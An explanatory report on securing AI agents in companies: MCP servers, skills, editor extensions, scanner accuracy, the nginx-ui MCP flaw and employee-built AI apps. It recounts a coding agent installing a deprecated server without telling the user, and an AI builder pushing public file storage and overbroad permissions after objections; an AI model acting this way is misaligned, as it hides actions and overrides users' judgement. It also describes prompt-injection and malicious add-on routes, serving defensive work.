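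A ban on personal use doesn't settle whether an employer may monitor employees' computers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and fired him for breaking such a ban. It held that the Romanian courts should have examined whether he knew the extent of the monitoring in advance and whether the employer could have used a less intrusive method.

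Employment law in some countries also gives workers' representatives a role. In Germany, a works council (the body employees elect to represent them) has a say over any technical system that can monitor behaviour or performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. Without an agreement, the council can go to court to stop the system. French employers with 50 or more employees must consult their elected staff committee before they introduce monitoring. In December 2024, the French regulator fined a company €40,000 over excessive surveillance that included software for measuring inactivity and taking screenshots. American law is generally looser, though New York State requires written notice of electronic monitoring.

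In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The court found that the employer wasn't monitoring staff, because they used private accounts and it couldn't see what they typed. An employer would have a weaker defence if it used a security product that collects prompts. A works council could reasonably object that these records also show who works slowly, who asks for help with basic tasks and who is looking for another job.

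### Limits a company can set

Elastic's queries show that a company can build a useful inventory without reading prompts. An employer could begin by recording tools, versions and permissions, and collect prompts only for agents that can reach sensitive systems, or only when a rule detects a dangerous action. But if an agent leaked customer records without triggering a rule, investigators might not know who or what told it to act, even though they would know which tools it had.

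An agreement with the works council can also forbid using these records in performance reviews, require that employees' names stay hidden until there is an incident, and require a second person to approve before anyone opens a recorded conversation. These rules are easier to trust if the software enforces them and logs each access.

The contract should limit how long Pluto can store data. Under its policy, Pluto keeps requests made through its own MCP server for 90 days, but it can keep other personal information for as long as reasonably necessary. It can also share anonymised data with third parties without restrictions and transfer personal information to a buyer of the company. A separate data processing agreement governs much of the customer data, so a customer should check there whether these terms extend to prompts. Removing an employee's name from a prompt doesn't make it anonymous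 if the text describes her job, her manager and a complaint she plans to file.

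## Checking add-ons before they are installed

When the support manager pasted a few lines into a settings file to connect her assistant to the ticketing system, her laptop downloaded a program and ran it with her permissions. According to Pluto Security's *The MCP Debrief*, such a program can use her saved credentials, read her home folder and reach everything on the network that her laptop can. It can do this before the AI model receives its first request, so an attacker who controls the add-on doesn't need prompt injection. Plug-ins for Claude Code get similar access. In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, Kapner (2026) points out that nobody centrally vets the plug-in marketplace and that no sandbox (a closed-off area for running untrusted programs) limits what a plug-in can do.

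Sometimes the AI agent picks the add-on itself. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) covers research by Glow Labs on coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of those sessions, the agent had apparently taken the server's name from its training data. The research covered only such sessions, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents install or suggest abandoned servers. In one session, the agent looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. A rule that employees must look up add-ons first would not have helped there. The check has to run at the moment of installation. Many coding agents already allow this through hooks, which are pieces of code that run at set points, such as before the agent carries out a command.

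### How a harmless add-on turns malicious

An author can publish a clean add-on, wait until people use it and then release a malicious version. Someone who takes over the author's account can do the same. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes launch settings that install such updates automatically whenever the AI tool starts. The owner of a remote server can make it malicious without users installing an update.

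Changes like these are common, though most are probably innocent. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but users can't tell from the registry whether a server has moved or someone has taken it over. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, which describe to the AI model what a server can do.

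At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. These changes look like authors correcting their own listings, but they would still have made a review from earlier that day out of date. Popularity can't replace a review either, because the number of stars a server had on GitHub had almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses Kraishan's scanner reported.

### How Pluto rates add-ons

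Pluto launched ClaudeSec, its catalogue for Anthropic's products, with 380 connectors, and rated 142 of them (37%) high risk. Pluto Security's *Claude Extension Ecosystem Security Practitioner Guide* later put the number of high-risk connectors at 143. Each catalogue entry lists the tools a connector offers to the AI model and what the connector can do, such as run commands, read files or control a browser. Pluto adds a risk rating, the reasons for it and, for some connectors, what it found in the source code.

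ToolUniverse, one high-risk example, looks like a catalogue of scientific tools but can run any Python program a user gives it. Another connector, Macos, is advertised as a simple way to control the desktop but runs any command without a filter. Pluto says both can be useful in the right setting. The 37% is therefore the share of connectors that could do serious damage if misused, and does not measure how many have malicious authors.

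Plutonium, which includes ClaudeSec, also offers the Plutonium Skill for requesting a risk check from inside an AI assistant. Pluto Security describes the result as a lightweight assessment based on existing catalogue entries, so the skill is little help with uncatalogued add-ons. According to Pluto Security, another free tool, MCP Inspector, is meant to check MCP servers themselves before installation. Checking servers directly matters because the official registry alone has more than fifty times as many servers as ClaudeSec had connectors.

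Plutonium also contains Market-Space, a marketplace that lists only add-ons that meet eight criteria. To see how the criteria work, suppose that the refund skill from the earlier example also downloads the latest refund rules from its author's personal website whenever it runs, and sends the order number to get the right ones.

| Pluto Security's criterion | What the invented refund skill does | Result |
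|---|---|---|
| Access limited to its purpose | Reads orders and payments, no other credentials | Pass |
| Same behaviour after review | Downloads new rules each time it runs | Fail |
| Open to inspection and documented | Explains every step of the script | Pass |
| Installation from a named package with a fixed version | Installs version 1.4 from a standard package manager | Pass |
| No changes to system or agent settings | Changes none | Pass |
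| Permission before destructive actions | Asks the manager before each refund | Pass |
| Data goes only to the named vendor | Sends order numbers to a personal website | Fail |
| Outside content treated as untrusted | Tells the agent to obey the downloaded rules | Fail |

Pluto would have to reject the skill, because an add-on must meet every criterion. All three failures come from the same download, and the skill's author could fix them by putting the rules in the package and releasing a new version whenever the rules change. The skill contains no malware, so a malware scanner would find nothing to block, but whoever controls the website next year could give the manager's agent new instructions.

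The criteria suit skills and local programs better than remote MCP servers, because a reviewer can't confirm that a remote server still runs the code they reviewed. In its announcement of Market-Space, Pluto doesn't say how many add-ons are listed there or how often it repeats a review.

### Two malicious editor extensions

In August 2026 Pluto published analyses of two groups of malicious VS Code extensions, which it named Nebula Deck and PhantomBoard. Both posed as planning boards, where users move task cards between columns. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor started, even if the user never opened the board.

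The Nebula Deck extension appeared under the names FocusDeck and LineDeck. It was listed as an offline planner, and the board did work, but the extension first downloaded a script. According to Pluto Security's *Nebula Deck*, the script led to code that hid inside a trusted Windows process and sought administrator rights. Pluto also recovered code for writing to the firmware chip, which holds the software that starts a computer before Windows loads. The attackers designed this code to put malware where it could survive both a reinstallation of Windows and a new disk. Pluto had not seen the firmware write succeed on a real computer or recovered the driver it needs, so it may never have worked.

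PhantomBoard consisted of three imitations of the planning service Trello, published under three accounts from 8 to 10 August. Each version that carried the payload requested a command from the attackers' server and ran whatever it returned. When Pluto queried the server, it received a command that led to XWorm, a common criminal tool for controlling a victim's computer and stealing passwords. Pluto Security's *PhantomBoard* reports that 61 of 71 antivirus engines detected the XWorm file, which supports Pluto's analysis.

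Pluto's own scanner found PhantomBoard. It flagged the first version for human review, although that version only opened the Windows calculator. It classified the next version as malicious because the code ran instructions from a fixed internet address, and it linked the other two extensions through the same address. For Nebula Deck, Pluto explains how identical code linked five versions, but not what first drew its attention.

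Catching LineDeck is useful evidence that Pluto's scanner can find real malware, though it doesn't show how many other malicious extensions the scanner missed. Microsoft acted on Pluto's report, removing LineDeck and banning its publisher about an hour after Pluto's post appeared on 12 August. A similar extension from a new publisher was available the next morning.

Pluto gives no install counts for the original Nebula Deck extensions or for PhantomBoard. The new listing had 55 installs when Pluto reported it, before Pluto had finished analysing its code. Pluto Security's *Nebula Deck Junior* reports that a related extension called Swimlane, which searched computers for cryptocurrency wallets, showed 1,184 installs. Published counts can be misleading. ThaiCERT's *Malicious VSX Extension “SleepyDuck” Found* warns that attackers may have inflated that extension's 14,000 downloads to make it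 look trustworthy. The number of victims is unknown in all these cases.

### Function hooks in Claude Code

Pluto also tested function hooks, a proposed way for plug-ins to change how Claude Code itself behaves. Anthropic engineer Alice Poteat opened the proposal on 3 September 2026. The feature was then in the software but switched off, and Poteat wrote that the community's response would probably decide its release, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Function Hooks*.

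Pluto found four trust gaps, including ways for a plug-in to read secrets without the user noticing, hide its capabilities, and imitate parts of Claude Code's interface. The imitation is a particular problem for companies that rely on approval prompts, because employees have to trust what the prompt shows them. Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to these findings. If it goes ahead with the feature, the gaps would be easier to close before many plug-ins depend on it.

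Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* describes how anyone able to change a shared project's settings could add a hook that runs commands on colleagues' computers. A company should therefore review project settings as well as the plug-ins employees install.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

The largest known case involves ClawHub, the main public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Koi, the startup that Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy that same month, disclosed a coordinated campaign there on 1 February 2026. By 5 February, the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. One account had published 677 of them, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). (The match with Swimlane's install count is a coincidence.)

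Many of the skills had names similar to those of popular ones. They stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data from Windows and Mac computers. To publish a skill, the attackers needed only a text file and an account more than a week old.

*SkillGate* (2026) estimates that the 1,184 skills made up roughly 20% of those then listed, which implies a total of about 6,000. ClawHub has since grown far beyond that, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to the risk today. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) covers 66,157 skills that ClawHub listed on 20 April. The researchers confirmed 627 of them as malicious, just under 1%. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in ClawHub's records.

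Other counts are lower because reviewers checked less. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills, counting copies of the same skill separately, but the researchers didn't have time to review everything their detectors had flagged. None of these figures measures how many employees installed a malicious skill. Removing a listing also doesn't necessarily remove the copies already on laptops.

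### How often scanners are right

Pluto's research team, led by Yotam Perkal, ran five public MCP scanners against malicious servers, and several reported nothing wrong. Pluto's summary of the test doesn't name the scanners or give a result for each, so readers can't tell whether MCP Inspector was among them or use the test to choose between scanners. Pluto also has a commercial interest in public scanners failing. The general result is still believable. Zhao and colleagues built 120 malicious servers for a test in 2025, and the scanner mcp-scan caught four, though newer versions may do better.

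False alarms are as much of a problem. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 servers and found that existing scanners flagged 96.89% of them as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Schipper (2026), who runs another scanner and so isn't a neutral judge, reports in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* that it put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. The size of the gap still suggests that these tools use different criteria for risk.

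Kraishan checked 294 alerts from a purpose-built scanner by hand and judged 165 of them (56%) correct. Alerts about software components without a fixed version were correct 93% of the time, since this weakness can be detected from a single line. Alerts about command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands, were correct only 17% of the time, because the flaw depends on what the program later does with its input. Kraishan also searched the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers for known patterns of hidden instructions and found none, although this method would miss disguised ones.

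Researchers have tested skill scanners more thoroughly. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tests Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) introduces a new scanner and compares it with four others. *After the Party* (2026) examines the scanners that ClawHub uses, including VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines.

| Scanner | Tested on | Bad skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Source |
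|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 140 skills | 91% | 55% | *The Devil Wears Markdown* |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | the same 140 skills | 85% | 67% | *The Devil Wears Markdown* |
| The new scanner | SkillTrustBench | 95% | 7% | *Scan Before You Install* |
| The new scanner | 1,000 cases from MalSkillBench | 91% | 1% | *Scan Before You Install* |
| VirusTotal | ClawHub listings | 25% | 15% | *After the Party* |

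The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different skills and defined a bad skill differently. The new scanner has the best figures, but its own developers ran that comparison. A rival, AgentSkillsScanner, missed far more malicious skills than the new scanner on one set and fewer on the other. Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026) reports that Tencent's free scanner flagged between 1.2% and 18.7% of harmless skills, depending on which language model judged them.

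VirusTotal's 25% probably understates its ability to find outright malware. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, of which the marketplace had judged 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risky behaviour by agents, flagged only 14 of them but three-quarters of the suspicious group. The marketplace's verdicts may rely partly on these scanners, so the comparison may not be fully independent.

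Because the scanners have such different targets, they seldom agree. Of the skills that any of the three flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. *Context Matters* (2026) used five scanners to examine 27,111 skills from another marketplace, and 72% of the flagged skills had an alert from only one scanner. A company that acted only when all three of Koc's scanners agreed might have fewer false alarms, but it would stop at most 14 of the 206 malicious skills.

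### What a clean scan is worth

The value of a clean result depends on the scanner's detection rate. Suppose a company scans 10,000 skills, 1% are malicious, as on ClawHub in April, and Cisco's scanner performs as it did in the test. It would catch about 91 of the 100 malicious skills, miss nine, and pass 4,455 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A skill with a clean result would then have about a 1 in 500 chance of being malicious, down from 1 in 100. The security team would also have more than 5,500 alerts to review, and only about one in 60 would be about a malicious skill.

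A scanner that caught only 4 in 120, like mcp-scan in the 2025 test, would miss 97 of the 100, so a clean result would leave the risk almost unchanged. A buyer who doesn't know a scanner's detection rate can't tell how much a clean result lowers the risk, and the rate in a published test may not hold against attackers who check their work against the same scanner. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among 150,108, and 262 of the 400 were in three marketplaces that already used security checks.

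A scan also covers only what the scanner could examine at the time. The harmful part of PhantomBoard was on the attackers' server, so a scan of the package alone would not have found XWorm. Scanners that use a language model also read text that an attacker may have written to mislead them. Tencent's team separates that text from the scanner's instructions, but says this is "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee".

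Even when an add-on isn't malicious, it can still carry other risks, such as prompt injection and security flaws in an honest developer's server.

A clean scan stays valid longer if the company installs exactly the version it scanned and tests each update before employees receive it. The company should also block add-ons from downloading more code if they can work without it. It can't control which version a remote server runs, so it should review changes to the tool descriptions and give the server an account with as little access as possible.

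## Securing MCP servers that are already running

An MCP server written in good faith can pass a malware scan and still carry out requests from unauthorized users once it is running. It usually holds a password or access key for the system behind it, so anyone who can send it requests can use that system without having either one. The best-documented case is MCPwn, a flaw that Pluto found in nginx-ui.

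### The missing login check in nginx-ui

nginx is a widely used web server, the software that delivers a site's pages and passes visitors' requests to the systems behind it. Administrators can manage it from a browser with nginx-ui, a free program with more than 11,000 stars on GitHub. When its developers added MCP support, administrators could also ask an AI assistant to change the web server's settings.

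nginx-ui had two entry points for this, meaning web addresses where a program accepts requests. The assistant opened a session at one and sent its commands to the other. The session entry point checked both the sender's network address and its login, but the command entry point checked only the network address. Even that check did nothing on a new installation, because the list of permitted addresses started out empty and nginx-ui treated an empty list as permission for everyone.

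According to Pluto Security, the missing login check exposed 12 tools. Five could only read information, such as configuration files. The other seven could make changes, and one could write a new configuration and load it immediately. An attacker could use these tools to redirect a site's traffic, record administrators' logins or take the site offline. The flaw's official number is CVE-2026-33032.

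Pluto reported the flaw on 4 March 2026. The maintainers wrote a fix on 14 March and released it the next day in version 2.3.4, along with an automated test that both entry points reject requests without a login. Pluto wrote in its post that the release came one day after its report, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild* repeats this. Pluto's own timeline shows a gap of eleven days, which is still quick.

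The public record of the flaw followed at the end of the month. Pluto's timeline gives the date as 28 March, while GCVE's *GHSA-H6C2-X2M2-MWHF* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, gives 30 March. In its own analysis, the security company Rapid7 (2026) dates Pluto's first technical post to 15 March, a month before Pluto warned about attacks. If that is right, attackers could study the details for two weeks before the official record alerted most security teams.

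Attacks were confirmed on 13 April. The intelligence company Recorded Future listed the flaw among 31 that attackers had exploited in March, and VulnCheck added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws. The Hacker News (2026) found no information about who the attackers were or what they had done. Tenable's *CVE-2026-33032* (2026) gives the flaw an EPSS score of 0.0005, a statistical forecast that it has a 0.05% chance of being exploited within 30 days. A company that prioritised patches by these forecasts would have put this flaw near the bottom of its list.

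Pluto also counted 2,689 nginx-ui installations that anyone on the internet could reach, in more than 50 countries. It found them with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, by looking for nginx-ui's icon. The icon doesn't show which version is running or whether MCP is on, so some of the 2,689 may not have been vulnerable. Installations behind a company firewall don't appear in the count, but an attacker already inside the network could reach them.

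### Whether the attacker also needed a secret

In its post, Pluto describes a takeover with no credentials, but the session entry point did check logins. An assistant had to supply the node secret, a key that nginx-ui uses for MCP connections, to open a session there. The commands in Pluto's demonstration included a session ID but no login.

Rapid7 describes an attack by someone without a login and mentions neither the secret nor the session. SC Media's *Nginx-ui MCP missing authentication flaw actively exploited* is more precise, limiting the attack to people "with access to a session ID". The Hacker News explains how an outsider could get one through a separate flaw, CVE-2026-27944, which let anyone download a full backup of nginx-ui and the keys to decrypt it. The backup contained the node secret. That flaw also scored 9.8, and version 2.3.3 fixed it.

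Pluto's description therefore fits versions before 2.3.3, where the backup flaw exposed the node secret. On 2.3.3, an attacker would have had to get a session ID or the secret some other way, so the 9.8 score probably overstates the danger for that version. On the older versions, the backup flaw looks like the worse of the two because the node secret is a valid login for MCP. An attacker who had it could probably have sent commands even if both entry points had checked for a login.

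Installing version 2.3.4 doesn't cancel a node secret that someone has already copied, so companies should also replace the secret. Fidelis Security advises replacing credentials, sessions and the site's private encryption keys after any exposure.

Sources also disagree about which version is safe. Pluto checked the source code and considers 2.3.4 fixed, but the official record lists versions up to 2.3.5 as vulnerable. Rapid7 therefore recommended 2.3.6, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* lists all earlier versions as affected. This guidance is now out of date, because GitLab lists a later flaw, CVE-2026-42220, that again undermined the node secret's protection and was fixed in 2.3.8.

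### Similar flaws in three other servers

Pluto has found related problems in several other MCP servers. These three differ in who maintains them and how an attacker could reach them.

| Server | What it gives an assistant access to | Public measure of use | Fixes for Pluto's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-atlassian | Jira and Confluence, for tasks and documents | more than 4 million downloads | 0.17.0 on 24 February 2026 |
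| CircleCI's official server | automated building and testing of software | more than 142,000 downloads a month | 0.16.1 on 9 June, 0.17.0 on 26 June |
| mcp-memory-service | notes the assistant has saved | more than 1,800 GitHub stars | 10.21.0 on 4 March, 10.25.1 on 6 March |

Downloads include repeat and automated installations, so these figures are not user counts. Pluto Security also found mcp-atlassian in almost every environment it examined, which is another sign of wide use.

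Atlassian, which makes Jira and Confluence, doesn't maintain the mcp-atlassian server. One flaw in the server, CVE-2026-27825 (CVSS 9.1), let someone sending a request save a file anywhere the server had permission to write. Another, CVE-2026-27826 (8.2), let the sender choose which address the server contacted. In network mode, the server accepted connections without a login from every network the computer was on. Someone on the same café Wi-Fi could therefore combine the flaws to run programs on a developer's laptop.

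Pluto hadn't seen anyone exploit these flaws when it published them. The project had no private channel for security reports, so Pluto publicly requested one on 10 February. It sent the details on 19 February, and the lead maintainer released the fix five days later. The changes Pluto describes add checks on file locations and web addresses but no login, so companies should still limit who can reach the server. A four-month-old copy on Docker Hub, a site for ready-to-run software, remained vulnerable.

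Larger organisations have had the same kind of flaw as CVE-2026-27826 in their MCP servers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city all had to fix it.

CircleCI's server had a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. One of its tools put a file name from the request straight into a command, without checking that it was only a file name. CircleCI's instructions also offered, as an interim option, a shared setup that required no login from callers and used the server's own access key. According to Pluto Security, an outsider could use the flaw and this setup together to run commands in a customer's build system. Pluto tested this against an imitation of CircleCI's service, so it confirmed that the server would submit the commands but didn't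 run them on the real service.

The other CircleCI flaw (8.3) let a malicious web page send requests to the server through a developer's browser. CircleCI fixed both flaws and switched logins on by default, although that could break customers' existing setups. The file name flaw could matter even on a server with no network access, because the AI model fills in the file name and prompt injection could influence what it writes.

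In mcp-memory-service, CVE-2026-33010 (severity 8.1) let any website the user visited read, change or delete everything the assistant had saved. OSV's *CVE-2026-33010* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, supports Pluto Security's account. A lesser flaw, CVE-2026-29787 (severity 5.3), revealed details of the computer. Network mode was off by default, and the user also had to allow anonymous access, although that was the easiest way to get the dashboard working. Pluto Security's claim that nobody had to misconfigure anything therefore goes a little too far.

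The maintainer fixed the lesser flaw on the day Pluto reported it and the more serious one two days later. Other researchers later found two more flaws in the same software. One, CVE-2026-50027 (severity 9.8), resembled the nginx-ui mistake because a group of entry points for documents had no login check, even if the owner had set up a login for the server. Version 10.67.1 fixes all four flaws.

### How many servers accept requests from strangers

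Pluto also searched the internet for exposed MCP servers and found 179 deployments, 147 of which (82%) accepted requests without a login. Pluto says they exposed production credentials and root access (full control of a computer). It doesn't explain in its summary how it found the 179 deployments or what requests it sent, so it isn't clear whether the 179 are typical of exposed servers.

The type of request matters because a server may list its tools for anyone but require a login to use them. The security company Knostic ran a similar scan in 2025, requesting lists of tools but not using any. Bitsight's researchers tried the standard web addresses for MCP and sent the message that normally opens a connection, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* goes further and reports how many servers returned real data.

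Other researchers counted different groups of servers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* covers every MCP service the company could find online on 28 April 2026. *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) uses data from AllMCPs, a server catalogue. GuidePoint Security looked only for servers started with uvx, a common tool for running Python programs, and called its results preliminary.

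| Source | Servers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pluto Security | 179 exposed deployments | 82% accepted requests without a login |
| Wiz | exposed servers in companies' cloud systems | about 70% listed their tools to strangers, about 42% returned real data |
| Aleinikov | 8,774 remote servers | 53% had no login |
| Censys | all MCP services it could find online | 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses |
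| GuidePoint Security | servers started with uvx | more than 2,000 open servers |

Most servers responded to strangers in all three studies that measured this. The percentages range from 53% to 82%, partly because the groups differ. Wiz's 42% comes closest to measuring harm, but it is still too high because some servers offer public information, such as product documentation, and don't need a login. At the other extreme, Censys found 687 services with tools for controlling a computer, including some that run commands.

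Scans can also miss serious flaws. The nginx-ui entry point for sessions did require a login, so a scan that tried only that entry point would have counted the server as protected. Reading the code can reveal such mistakes. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* describes a review of about 300 official MCP servers that found flaws in three database servers, including one in Apache Pinot with a score of 10.0. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that 3.1% to 8.6% of more than 19,000 published MCP projects contain exploitable flaws, though many of them may have few or no users.

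### What to fix first

Most of these cases involve some mix of three weaknesses: a missing login, a server that accepts connections from every network, and an access key that lasts too long and allows too much. Open network access is usually the one to fix first because a company can restrict it in minutes without waiting for an update.

A program can accept connections only from its own computer, or from every network that computer joins. In June 2025 the security company Backslash found hundreds of servers, out of 7,000, that were open to anyone on the same local network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. If the support manager is the only person who uses her ticketing server, it doesn't need to accept connections from other computers. It may not even need a network connection to the assistant. A server shared by a team does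 need one, but a firewall can limit access to the people who use it.

Limiting a server to one computer doesn't protect it from malicious web pages, because the browser runs on that computer too. The server also has to check which website a request comes from. Many developers leave such checks to their toolkit, but the official Python toolkit had this protection off by default, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025).

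The next step is to install the latest version and require a login at every entry point, including those that only receive commands. If no fixed version exists, the company should switch off MCP or take the server offline. A login is necessary even when the connection is encrypted, because encryption stops others from reading a message on its way to the server but doesn't stop a stranger from sending one.

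If strangers could have reached the server, the company should also replace its access keys and check the logs for changes nobody can explain. It should fix the security gap before replacing the keys, or an attacker could steal the new ones too.

Replacing a key does little lasting good if the new one has the same wide permissions and no expiry date. *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a study by the security company Hush Security of about 82,000 MCP settings files on public GitHub pages. In 12% of the places where a credential belonged, someone had written it directly into the file. Of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% covered a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials with a known expiry policy, 80% didn't expire by default. The study covered public files, so companies' private files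 may be better or worse.

The owner of an exposed key has to cancel it at the service that issued it, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of a file after the key is deleted. Hush found 243 settings files where the current version was clean but an older one still contained a secret.

The support manager's new key should only let her agent read and answer her own department's tickets, and it should expire after a few weeks. No one else should use it. If ten colleagues share a key, the ticketing system records all their agents' actions under one account, and nobody can tell whose agent closed two hundred tickets. For similar reasons, according to Pluto Security, the official MCP guidance forbids a server from accepting a key meant for another service and passing it on.

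Companies can use the MCP Top 10, still in beta, as a broader checklist. It comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks. Four of its ten categories cover most of the flaws above: exposed secrets, permissions that grow over time, command injection, and weak logins or access rules. Two more cover missing activity logs and unapproved servers. The remaining four are malicious tool descriptions, compromised software suppliers, manipulation of what an agent is trying to do, and agents that receive hostile or excessive information. Incidents often fit several categories. For example, CircleCI's file name flaw involved command injection, a missing login and a powerful access key.

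### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changes

The revision of 28 July 2026 removes the need for sessions. Each request now carries the information needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer it without knowing about earlier requests. A server built this way has to check every request, because it can't rely on a login from the start of a session as nginx-ui did. But a developer can still leave the check out, and none of the changes Pluto describes makes a login compulsory.

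Requests also now include the name of the tool being called in a header, a short label that other systems can read without opening the whole message. A company that routes its MCP traffic through a gateway could use a simple rule to allow "read ticket" and block "close ticket". The gateway can't stop an attacker who connects directly to the server, so the company also has to block direct connections.

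The revision also tightens the rules for OAuth, which lets an employee give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. The assistant's software must now check which login service issued an approval, which makes it harder for a fake service to pose as the real one. The revision moves away from letting any app register itself automatically with a login service. Apps will instead identify themselves through a published document that the service can look up.

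These benefits will probably arrive slowly. In April 2026, 89.4% of the services Censys found used the March 2025 version of the protocol. Clients and servers can still agree to use an older version, so a company that updates one side may see no change until it updates the other.

### What Pluto's product can repair

A product like Pluto's can find a server, check its version against known flaws and warn the security team if it is vulnerable. If the product has enough control over the laptop, it can also block the server or change its settings so that only the laptop itself can connect. This is useful for a company with hundreds of different servers, and more so when a server's maintainer is a volunteer who may take weeks to respond.

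A security product can't add the missing login check to nginx-ui or make mcp-atlassian reject unsafe file locations. Those fixes have to be made in the software itself, usually by its maintainer. The maintainer also chooses the defaults, and a good default can protect more people than a security product. After CircleCI turned logins on by default, every customer who installed the new version and kept that setting was safer, including those who had never heard of the flaw.

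Whoever runs the system behind the server is responsible for access keys. Pluto may be able to see that the support manager's agent uses an administrator's key, but someone who controls the ticketing system has to issue one with more limited access.

Pluto may also miss some of the servers that most need repair. Its inventory relies heavily on data from employees' computers, while nginx-ui normally runs on a company's web servers. If an administrator switched on MCP there and never connected an assistant from a laptop, the laptop would hold no record of it. Pluto recommends that companies look for servers their employees have published as well as those they have installed. To find the published ones, companies would need data from their cloud systems and network.

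In April 2026, OX Security reported that a design decision in Anthropic's official MCP toolkits could let attackers run commands, and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. Anthropic called this expected behaviour and did not change the toolkits, so the maintainers of each affected project have to add their own protection. Until they do, a company can only isolate the affected servers or stop using them.

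## Finding and fixing apps built by employees

Unlike most MCP servers, an app that an employee built with AI often has no maintainer who can release a fix, and the security team may not know it exists. Bahat's main example is a finance employee at a large corporation who made a tool containing information about customers and churn (which customers leave), and left it open to the public web. According to Under30CEO, the employee only wanted to work faster. Under30CEO doesn't name the company or say whether any outsider opened the tool, so readers can't check the story. But other researchers have found many similar apps.

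### How an internal app becomes public

The support manager's page of complaints by region could end up the same way. She describes the page to an AI builder such as Lovable, Replit or Base44, connects it to the ticketing system and clicks to publish it. These platforms host apps on their own domains by default, according to PPC Land's (2026) summary of a Wired article about such apps. She thinks of the page as internal, but it is outside the company's network.

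Whether a stranger can open the page depends partly on its visibility setting. According to Red Access, the Israeli security company behind the largest study of the problem, new apps on some platforms were public unless the user changed that setting. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), which reports this, doesn't name the platforms. Keeping the address secret is poor protection, because Google and other search engines had indexed many of the apps Red Access found.

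A public address would do less harm if the app made visitors log in, but someone who asks for a chart of complaints may not think to ask for a login too. Security researcher Joel Margolis told Wired that these tools "do what you ask them to do" and won't add security unless asked. A few of the apps Red Access found would have let a stranger become an administrator and, in some cases, remove the existing administrators.

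The app also needs an access key to fetch the tickets, and the AI builder may put that key in the code that runs in each visitor's browser. In TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore*, Krti Tallam, an engineer at Kamiwaza AI, describes seeing this more than once in small sales dashboards. Anyone who opens such a page can read the key with the browser's built-in tools and use it to query the company's data directly. Adding a login to the page later won't stop a person who has already copied the key. Some services, such as the database provider Supabase, issue keys that are safe to show only if the owner has set rules in the database about who can read what.

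Sometimes the AI itself recommends an unsafe option. The consultancy Thoughtworks asked a team to expand a video tool that a marketing employee had built with AI. The AI suggested making the tool's file storage public and, when the team objected, replied that every company does this. It also gave an account far broader permissions than the task required. The team caught both mistakes, but the marketing employee might not have known to object.

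### What the 60% figure measures

Bahat says about 60% of the risks Pluto detects come from tools made by people who aren't developers. She ranks finance as the largest source, followed by marketing, legal and then developers. SC Media's similar list comes from the same TechCrunch interview that Under30CEO relays, so it isn't independent support.

The percentage and the ranking are hard to combine. If both count the same thing, finance, marketing and legal together make up at most 60% of the risks, so legal, the smallest of the three, makes up at most 20%. Developers rank below legal, so they account for less than 20%, and more than 20% of the risks have no stated source. Those risks might come from tools that nobody at the customer built, such as downloaded add-ons, or the ranking might measure something else, such as severity.

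Even an exact share wouldn't show whose apps are more dangerous. Suppose Pluto finds 100 risks at a company with 10,000 employees. Of these, 60 come from non-developers' apps, 15 from developers' apps, and the rest from add-ons.

| Invented company | Non-developers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 9,500 | 500 |
| Apps built | 200 | 300 |
| Risks detected | 60 | 15 |
| Risks per 100 employees | 0.6 | 3 |
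| Risks per 100 apps | 30 | 5 |

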